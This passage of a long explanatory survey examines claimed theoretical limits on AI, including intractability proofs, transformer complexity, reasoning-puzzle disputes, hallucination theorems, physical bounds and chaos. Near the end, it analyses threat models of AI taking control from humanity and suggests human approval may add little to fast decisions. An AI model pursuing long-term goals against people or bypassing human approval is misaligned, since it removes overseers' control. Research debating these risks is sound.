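The appendix to the proof avoids this gap by requiring M to learn "regardless of the distribution". The theorem is then about a method that can learn any pattern a suitable program can reproduce, which building AGI does not require. Guerzhoy adds that computer scientists have long known that some easily computed functions cannot be learned. One example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output.

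The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, yet a convolutional network learned to do this in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning may be practical when situations are simple enough, so they could reply that ImageNet is still a simple problem. But Guerzhoy also gives the example of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can learn this rule from data however large the images are.

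A possible defence is that the proof only allows distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy answers that this still allows data that no person would produce. Human behaviour is much more structured. For example, a record of people's chess moves must mostly follow the rules of chess.

Van Rooij and colleagues also claim, implausibly, that existing AI systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Even if 10¹⁸ of them were replies a person might give to a given question, random typing would produce one only about once in 40 billion attempts. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply one time in ten would easily beat chance.

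This success does not contradict the theorem, which is about how the necessary resources grow as situations get longer, across all the distributions it covers. For the same reason, the theorem cannot show that a particular system trained on human data must do badly.

Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for psychologists, repeats their conclusion and adds that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, but it doesn't address Guerzhoy's objection.

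Their argument does succeed against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They point out that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice needs a feasible method that is guaranteed to find its target. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But people often find things without having a method that is guaranteed to find them.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A problem is NP-hard because of its hardest cases, and many of its other cases may be easy. Each rule in the switch puzzle names three switches, but a fast method exists if each rule names only two. Given the rule "A is up or B is up", putting A down forces B up, which may force another switch, and a program can follow these consequences until it finishes or finds a contradiction. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia theorem to calling one particular puzzle hard because the general problem is hard, without checking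 what kind of puzzle it is.

Worst-case results are especially difficult to apply to learning. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, note that statistical problems are about average cases, so it has been difficult to prove them hard from worst-case assumptions. They use NP-hardness to prove a narrower result, that a fast learner may need more examples than a slow one. A developer with plenty of data might be able to accept needing more examples.

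Average-case hardness would not by itself show that human behaviour is hard to learn either. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly, are hard on average if and only if the learning problem of estimating the length of the shortest program that fits the data well is hard on average. But a problem counts as hard on average if it is hard on some samplable distribution, and that distribution need not resemble human behaviour.

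Case 2 rules out success only for programs of at most *k* bits, so the proof as stated does not cover a learner that may use a program much larger than the smallest perfect one. Developers often train networks with far more adjustable weights than a task needs, partly because large networks are easier to train. Hirahara describes his result as only "somewhat close" to the setting in which a learner may use any efficient program.

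Critics of complexity arguments also distinguish between how fast the computation needed grows with problem size and how much is needed in practice. The essay *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that most results in complexity theory describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit, and concludes that they set no practical bounds on AI or people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that an AI could use more resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence might bring a disproportionate reward. For instance, a company that plans slightly better delivery routes than its rivals could win most of the market without finding the best possible routes.

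### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks a valid proof would have to describe human-like behaviour precisely in mathematical terms, and then show that this behaviour is hard to learn even with an inductive bias suited to it.

An example of human behaviour that is hard to learn doesn't necessarily show that machines can't match people. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, so some records of their behaviour might contain the outputs of functions that no program can feasibly learn. For example, someone might encrypt a message with a one-time pad, which combines it with a secret string of random symbols. No learner could predict the result without seeing the pad, but neither could another person.

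The records might also include the person's written working, which would make the method easier to learn. If people only follow algorithms similar to known ones, a learner might find the code it needs in its training data. Guerzhoy therefore thinks a repaired proof would have to identify a hard part of human behaviour that is interesting in its own right. He has not proved that human behaviour is easy to learn, and the question remains open.

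Even a valid proof of this kind would only be about learning to imitate people. In AI-by-Learning, all the information about the task comes from examples of behaviour. An AGI only has to do most cognitive tasks about as well as people do, and it can learn from other kinds of feedback. A chess program can learn from whether it wins, and a program that writes proofs can learn from whether a proof checker accepts them.

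Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also appeals to evolution, a physical process that has produced human intelligence. If producing it were intractable for every physical process, humans would exist only because of an exponentially unlikely event. He finds it easier to believe that P equals NP, in which case problems that look intractable would be tractable.

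This is a good reply to the claim that no feasible process could create human-level intelligence. It is less effective against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour. Evolution also took billions of years and involved an enormous number of organisms. A process can be tractable in the mathematical sense and still require far more resources than engineers have.

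### Unproved assumptions and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The no free lunch theorem needs only counting, but the Ingenia theorem depends on the assumption that some problems in NP lie outside a class called BPP. BPP contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly by making random choices, with only a small chance of error. Most experts believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would put every NP problem in BPP, contradicting that assumption. A reader in *Research paper*, an online forum discussion, pointed out that they acknowledge the dependence on an unproved assumption only in a footnote and the appendix.

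Related results often assume more. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) shows that learning is NP-hard in a standard model where the learner only has to be approximately correct with high probability. The proof assumes that there is a very secure way to disguise computer programs and that a conjecture about the lengths of logical proofs is true.

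The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the hardest switch puzzles take exponentially growing time, is a stronger assumption than the one behind the Ingenia theorem. According to Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. That result does not put NP inside BPP, because a growth rate can be slower than exponential and still exceed every fixed power of *n*. The function 2^√*n* is an example:

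| Growth rate | Steps when *n* = 10,000 | Time at 10¹⁸ steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 10⁸ | far less than a second |
| 2^√*n* | about 10³⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 2^*n* | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | about 10²⁹⁸⁵ years |

The Ingenia theorem rules out only methods whose running time stays below some fixed power of *n*, so it does not need the hypothesis. It does assume that NP is not contained in BPP, and if that assumption were false, the theorem would give no reason to think that learning is hard. Proving the assumption would not solve the theorem's problem with human behaviour.

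### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

The Ingenia theorem says too little about which behaviour a machine has to learn. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, finds a similar gap in most claims about AGI. He argues that such claims have no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and data. An agent's generality is then its average performance:

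*G*(*A*) = E[Π(τ, *A*; *B*)]

Here Π is agent *A*'s score on task τ with budget *B*, and the average is over tasks drawn from the chosen distribution. A system that scores 0.9 on office work and 0.2 on household repairs would average 0.83 if 90% of the tasks were office work, but 0.27 if 90% were repairs.

Majumdar uses this approach to reject several common definitions of AGI. No system can solve every problem, because some problems are undecidable, and the no free lunch theorem rules out a system that learns every possible task. He thinks "human-level" is also too vague, because people differ and no standard list of human tasks exists. People are not general in an absolute sense either, since they do badly at tasks such as large-scale arithmetic. The Legg-Hutter score similarly depends on the choice of reference machine, which determines how much each environment counts.

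Asking for a precise task distribution is useful, but the choice of distribution does not always matter. If a machine did at least as well as a typical person on every task in a family, it would also do so on average, however often each task came up. The choice matters most for systems that are very good at some tasks and poor at others.

Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can make an agent stop qualifying as an AGI. How serious this is depends on what counts as a small change. One of his measures is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tasks. If scores range from 0 to 1 and this difference is 0.01, the average score can change by at most 0.01, so only an agent that barely qualified could lose its status. His other measure also treats slight changes to the tasks themselves as small, so rewording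 every question could count as a small change and still cause many failures.

His last result is that no program can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it is an AGI, even with a fixed definition. He concludes that a self-improving AI cannot safely rely on certifying its own generality. As with the halting problem, it is still possible to get good evidence about particular systems. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen tasks would usually estimate an agent's success rate to within about one percentage point. But the test requires a random sample of the tasks that matter, and nobody has one for human work as a whole.

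## Proved limits of language models

Majumdar's results apply to agents of any design. Other theorems are about language models, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer. Some of these theorems limit what a transformer can compute before it writes anything, while others are supposed to show that language models will always give some false answers.

### One pass through a transformer

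A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. It revises these lists in a fixed number of layers, partly by averaging information from other tokens. Each pass through the layers produces one new token, which the model adds to the text before the next pass.

A language model uses the same number of layers for easy and hard questions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theorems that compare a single pass through these layers to a circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another.

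The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth is the same for every input length and their number of gates stays below some fixed power of that length. The circuits can use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

The main theorem is that a single pass through a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰. The proof replaces each layer with a circuit. Majority gates can average any number of inputs in a fixed number of steps, so a fixed number of layers needs only a circuit of fixed depth. The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, which is realistic because models usually store them in 16 or 32 bits.

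*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a task that is probably outside TC⁰. The task, called composing permutations, is like working out the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. If the task is outside TC⁰, then for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long for a transformer to handle in a single pass.

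Nobody has proved that this task is outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. In that case the theorem would exclude very little.

The theorem also doesn't show how long a list has to be before a model fails. Combining a million instructions in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, would take only 20 rounds. If each layer could carry out one round, 20 layers would be enough.

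### Writing out the steps

A person would probably solve the cup problem by writing down the order after each instruction. If the cups start as ABCDE and the first instruction is to swap the first and third cups, the new order is CBADE. If the next instruction is to move the last cup to the front, the order becomes ECBAD. Each step is easy, and the person doesn't have to remember the order because it is written down.

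A language model can do the same by writing intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. Each new token requires another pass, and each pass can use everything written so far. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer writing *T* intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can. They also trained small transformers on composing permutations and other tasks that seem to require many steps in sequence. A few layers were enough when the transformers wrote intermediate steps, but otherwise they needed many layers or failed altogether.

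If the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, they can simulate any Turing machine by writing tokens that record what the machine does at each step. To find the symbol on the current square of the tape, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to get its position, finds the machine's last visit to that square, and reads what the machine wrote there.

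If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer with realistic precision is still limited to TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) concludes that many reasoning problems may need a number of steps proportional to the input's length. Like the universal approximation theorem, these results do not guarantee that training will find suitable weights, as the paper acknowledges. Real models can also read only a limited amount of text at once, though the limit is often hundreds of thousands of tokens.

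### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how well reasoning in writing works in practice. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they gave four kinds of puzzle to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

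A puzzle with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Before the largest disc can move, the player has to move all the others out of the way, and afterwards has to move them back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, and allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and soon fell to zero. Near this point they started writing less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Including a correct method in the prompt did not help. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

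Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the longest solutions would not fit within the token limit. Each move takes about ten tokens:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

This explains why no model could list a solution for 15 discs, but not why models failed with eight. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they were cutting their answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". However, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move usually came at around move 40 with eight discs, and within about the first 100 moves with ten, so the models were making mistakes rather than abbreviating. The current version of their paper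 leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs.

Lawsen also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. In the puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor can be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, there is no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases, but they point out that models mostly failed even with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

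Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. This is a fair reason to exclude programs from their experiment, but someone who wants to know what AI can do should count a correct program as a solution.

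### Small errors in long tasks

The theorem about TC⁰ does not explain these failures, because the models were allowed to write out their steps and each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy. The smallest disc moves every other turn, always to the next peg in the same direction. On the remaining turns, there is only one legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that the models knew what to do but made mistakes in doing it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is:

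*H* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has about the same chance of completing 693 steps. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can handle.

A constant error rate doesn't fully fit the Hanoi results, though. A model with an even chance of making a mistake by move 40 would finish a 31-move puzzle only about 58% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost perfectly. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy can fall as a task goes on, partly because models err more after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models were not affected by seeing their earlier mistakes.

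To separate planning from execution, researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as the researchers named the words. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps at once. Its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

### Building a reliable system from an unreliable model

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, a fresh copy of the model received the current position, the previous move and a general strategy. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next copy.

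The system asked for several answers at each step and accepted one once it was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw away answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were more likely to be wrong. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the chance of accepting the right one with a lead of *k* votes is:

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

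Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, a run of a million steps would almost certainly fail. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a mistake at any step to about one in a billion, so the whole run has about a 99.9% chance of success. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was not always true. One step took 18 rounds of voting, but the system finished without a mistake.

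The model could not reliably make a thousand moves in one answer, but a system built from it made a million, so a limit on a component need not limit the system. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution.

Newer models still have trouble with long tasks when they work alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. Success in one kind of puzzle did not guarantee success in another. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, but it solved only the easiest Sudoku.

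In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) compared models with and without the ability to run code. The task was to find the next term of a hidden logical formula from 220 possible answers, given the earlier terms and 32 examples of the formula's output. The model had to work out how the known terms affected each example before it could identify the new one.

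| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

With 127 known terms, there are about 4,000 combinations of term and example to check, which is laborious for a model but easy for a program. Running the program was essential, since two smaller models scored close to chance on the next term when the researchers let them keep a program that had worked but stopped them from running it.

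### Theorems about hallucination

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Several theorems are supposed to show that hallucinations are inevitable, but they define the term differently. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) describes some of the earlier ones. Ziwei Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, and show that no model can learn every computable function. By that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists.

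Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a calibrated language model, whose probabilities match how often things are true, must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. But developers can train a model to decline questions about such facts instead of guessing.

Karpowicz's own theorem treats a model as a collection of components that each have some knowledge and compete to influence the answer. He lists four properties that an ideal way of combining them would have:

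- Components report what they know truthfully.
- The answer expresses no more confidence than their knowledge supports.
- Every component with relevant knowledge contributes.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

He proves that no method can have all four when the components compete over a fact they all hold. The proof uses a result from the economics of auctions, that truthful bidding, an efficient outcome and payments that add up to zero cannot always be combined.

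A second version of the theorem is about probabilities. Suppose two components assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to the correct next word. A common penalty for a forecast is −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. The components' penalties are about 0.15 and 3.32, which average 1.74. If the model averages the two probabilities, its forecast is 50% and its penalty is 1. This gap of 0.74 would disappear if the components gave the same probability. Karpowicz interprets such gaps as confidence that did not come from the components.

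In a third version, a similar gap appears inside a transformer, but the size of the gap depends on how the analyst divides the transformer into components. As Karpowicz acknowledges, none of the three versions proves that an answer must be false, because excess confidence can accompany a correct answer.

His example also shows how a model can avoid a falsehood. A user asks how trade talks ended, and the model has information that they took place but not about their outcome. It could invent an agreement, or answer that the countries were negotiating but that it has no information on the result. He considers the second answer less than ideal because the user may find it unsatisfying, but it is true and useful.

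### Reducing false answers

No theorem can show that every possible system must give false answers, because a program that always replies "I don't know" never gives one. Karpowicz's theorem does not determine how often a useful model guesses when it should decline to answer, which is the practical question. The theorem is compatible with a model that answers 60 of 100 factual questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines the rest, and with one that also answers 60 correctly but guesses wrongly on only two.

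Karpowicz also describes a more hopeful result by Suzuki and colleagues, who showed that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. How much guessing is acceptable depends on what a model is for. Karpowicz expects a medical system to lean towards truthfulness and a writing tool towards imagination.

Developers can also add checks outside the model. Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, a program can determine whether an answer follows from an approved body of evidence. A hospital could use such a program to block any statement about drug doses that its reference database did not support. This would keep claims the model made up about doses from reaching patients, but it would not catch errors in the database.

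## Physical limits and limits on prediction

The limits on transformers apply to one design, and developers can often get around them with written steps, tools or outside checks. No machine can escape the laws of physics, but brains are subject to them too, so those laws could keep machines near human ability only if people were already close to the limits they set.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

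In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit of memory can be 0 or 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 either way, so afterwards nobody can tell which it was. The entropy of the memory, which measures how many states it could be in, falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least this much. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain *Q*/*T* of entropy when they absorb an amount of heat *Q*. This gives Landauer's bound:

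*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, the bound is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at this bound would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Rough estimates of what brains and chips actually do are far lower:

| | Power | Operations per second | Energy per operation, as a multiple of Landauer's bound |
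|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain (signals between neurons) | 20 watts | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 7 million to 70 million |
| Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 (16-bit calculations) | 700 watts | 10¹⁵ | 240 million |

A signal between neurons is not equivalent to a calculation on a chip, and either may involve erasing many bits. But even if each calculation erased 1,000 bits, the chip would still use about 240,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase them. A machine can also draw far more power than a brain. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

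Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to turn Landauer's bound into a limit on intelligence. A system's intelligence is its weighted score on a set of tasks, and the theorem sets a minimum for the power it needs per unit of intelligence:

power / intelligence ≥ *cF* / (*ατ*)

Here *c* is Landauer's minimum energy per bit, *F* is the factor by which the hardware exceeds that minimum, *τ* is the length of the run, and *α* is the most intelligence a system can get from one irreversible operation, meaning one that erases a bit. A run with *N* such operations uses *FNc* joules and yields at most *αN* units of intelligence, so *N* cancels out.

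Nobody has measured *α*, so the theorem gives no figure for how intelligent a 20-watt or a one-gigawatt machine could be. The theorem also assumes that intelligence requires erasure. Perrier argues that planning merges possible futures and overwrites memories, both of which are irreversible. But a computer can in principle do any calculation with almost no erasure if it keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer and then runs backwards to clear its memory, though this takes more time and memory. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the approach generalises.

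A sequel looks at how much energy a system can save by knowing something about its tasks. Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, compares reusable structure, such as a trained network's weights, to a chemical catalyst. The main theorem is:

log₂(speed-up) ≤ bits of information about the class of tasks + a constant

Suppose a system has to find a 30-bit rule by trial and error, which means searching about a billion candidates. If its weights already contain ten bits of the rule, only about a million candidates remain, so the search is 1,024 times shorter. A table of stored answers does not count as a catalyst, because its advantage disappears as new tasks arrive. Acquiring the information also takes energy, so a catalyst has to be used often enough to save at least that much.

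The theorem assumes that each missing bit doubles the amount of searching needed, and under that assumption the limit it sets is high. Ten more bits can reduce the search by another factor of 1,024, and erasing ten bits at Landauer's bound takes only 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

*Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) also applies Landauer's bound to storage. It counts at least *kT* ln 2 of energy per bit each time a system refreshes its memory. For a trillion bits at room temperature, that is about three billionths of a joule per refresh. Training and running AI systems uses a great deal of energy, but Landauer's bound accounts for hardly any of it.

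### What a superintelligence could not do

Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of fundamental limit:

| Kind of limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, Landauer's bound, a maximum speed of computation, and a maximum amount of information in a finite space with finite energy |
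| Real time | Experiments on things like organisms, economies and the weather take time if nobody can simulate them accurately, and large simulations take time too |
| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy rule out some logically possible arrangements of matter, and building the others takes time and resources |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control |
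| Complexity | Some problems need impractical amounts of computing, at least in the worst case |
| Logic | Gödel's theorem and the halting problem limit what anyone can prove or compute |

Some of these limits are extremely remote, such as Bremermann's limit, which caps the speed of computation at about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. The limits on experiments and building are much closer. A machine might design a new variety of apple tree in a minute, but would then have to wait years for it to bear fruit.

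People have to wait for the tree too. A machine could still make better use of the time by planting thousands of varieties at once, choosing them so that it learned as much as possible from each, and analysing the results immediately. How much faster its research would go depends on how much of the time people now spend waiting rather than thinking.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Imprecise measurement matters most in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly gives the standard formula for how far ahead anyone can predict such a system. If the initial error is *ε*, the error after time *t* is at least *Cεe*^(*λt*), where *C* is a constant and *λ* measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance *δ*, which happens no later than:

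*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*δ*/(*Cε*))

Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement bring small gains in time. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees:

| Initial error | Doublings to reach 3.2 degrees | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 5 | 10 days |
| 0.05 degrees | 6 | 12 days |
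| 1,024 times smaller than 0.1 degrees | 15 | 30 days |
| About a million times smaller than 0.1 degrees | 25 | 50 days |

In this example, measurements 1,024 times more accurate extend the forecast by only 20 days. The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors on small scales grow faster than errors on large ones.

In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc, according to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. A player who knew the position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would be uncertain of it by more than two centimetres after 12 bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use limits like this to question the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability. They consider a mind with unlimited computing power that still obeys the laws of physics.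 Any limit on such a mind also applies to less powerful ones.

Chaos limits how good some skills can get, but it leaves many other things predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular afternoon in 2040, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January.

Ganguly also combines chaos with Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no program can work out its own prediction horizon for every chaotic environment. The proof is only a sketch. It relies partly on the fact that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, but this does not show that the system cannot prove a particular fact about its own forecasts. Even if the result is right, it rules out only a method that works in every environment. Weather forecasters estimate their horizon by comparing old forecasts with what happened, and a machine could do the same.

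Ganguly suggests that the errors language models make in long chains of reasoning may be a similar effect, though he offers this only as an illustration. The comparison is weak because a model can check and correct an earlier step, while nobody can check a forecast of next month's weather until next month.

### Whether unpredictability protects people

Some researchers find the limits on prediction reassuring. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that an unpredictable world would reduce the advantage of a superhuman planner. They still expected AI to surpass people in fields such as software engineering, hacking and marketing.

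They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as making a company as valuable as possible over ten years. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, whereas a company may have to follow a strategy for years to find out whether it works. They say AI could take control from humanity only if some systems had long-term goals and were much more powerful than AI with only short-term goals. Otherwise people could use short-term AI to defend themselves, so the relevant contest is between an AI planner and people with AI assistance.

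Barak and Edelman doubt that the AI planner would have a large advantage. Sophisticated weather models are much more accurate than simple ones over a few days, but over longer periods all forecasts approach the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where a plan also depends on the reactions of many other people. An AI might therefore be a far better engineer than a human, but it would be only a slightly better chief executive, if better at all.

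Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

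If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. The figures suggest that other qualities matter more. But chief executives of larger companies score higher, even though running a larger company means dealing with more people and probably planning further ahead. The table also compares people only with each other, so it cannot show what a planner far outside the human range would achieve.

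They also mention training as an obstacle. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a long task, and any step may lead to a dead end, it may have hardly any successes to learn from. But as with mistakes in long puzzles, a small improvement in reliability at each step makes much longer tasks feasible.

### Acting without a long-range forecast

One reply is that an AI could do a lot of damage over short horizons. Breaking into a computer network may take hours, and the attacker can see at once whether it has worked. Barak and Edelman answer that defenders would have AI too, and could use it to write software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. This might be enough if defenders have comparable AI and use it in time, conditions that have little to do with chaos.

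How much people would add to their own side also matters. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. No major tournament with such teams seems to have been held since much stronger programs arrived, presumably because the human players would no longer contribute anything. If business went the same way, waiting for human approval would slow a company down without improving its decisions.

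A reader of the essay objects that an AI needs only one successful long-range plan, so the argument would have to show that no such plan exists. That standard is too high for an essay explicitly not presented as a proof. Another reader doubts that scientists have short-term goals, and points out that Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work. If research requires this kind of foresight, it is harder to separate AIs that are useful engineers from AIs that are risky long-term planners.

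An agent can also control a system it cannot forecast. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* notes that vibrating the pendulum fast enough holds it upright, where its behaviour is predictable. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting when someone will open a window.

Where control is impossible, a planner can choose plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable part. In an online discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter points out that a capable adviser would suggest such plans. Good pinball players can often do something similar by catching the ball on a raised flipper and aiming the next shot from rest. This removes most of the uncertainty, although *You can’t predict a game of pinball* presents the game as a case where chaos limits skill.

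Plans can also change as events unfold. Suppose two rival shops can each predict demand a week ahead, but one adjusts its prices every hour and the other once a month. The faster shop has a large advantage even though it can't predict any further ahead. Digital systems may gain most from constant revision because they can monitor many things at once and react quickly. Constant revision does not help with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as where to build a factory, and Barak and Edelman's argument is most convincing for those decisions.

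*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos could also be used to show that people cannot achieve much. Someone who accepts the argument only for machines has to believe that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which is hard to reconcile with continuing scientific progress.

### AI forecasters against skilled people

Forecasting tournaments are a more direct way to find out how much better than humans a forecaster could be. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04.

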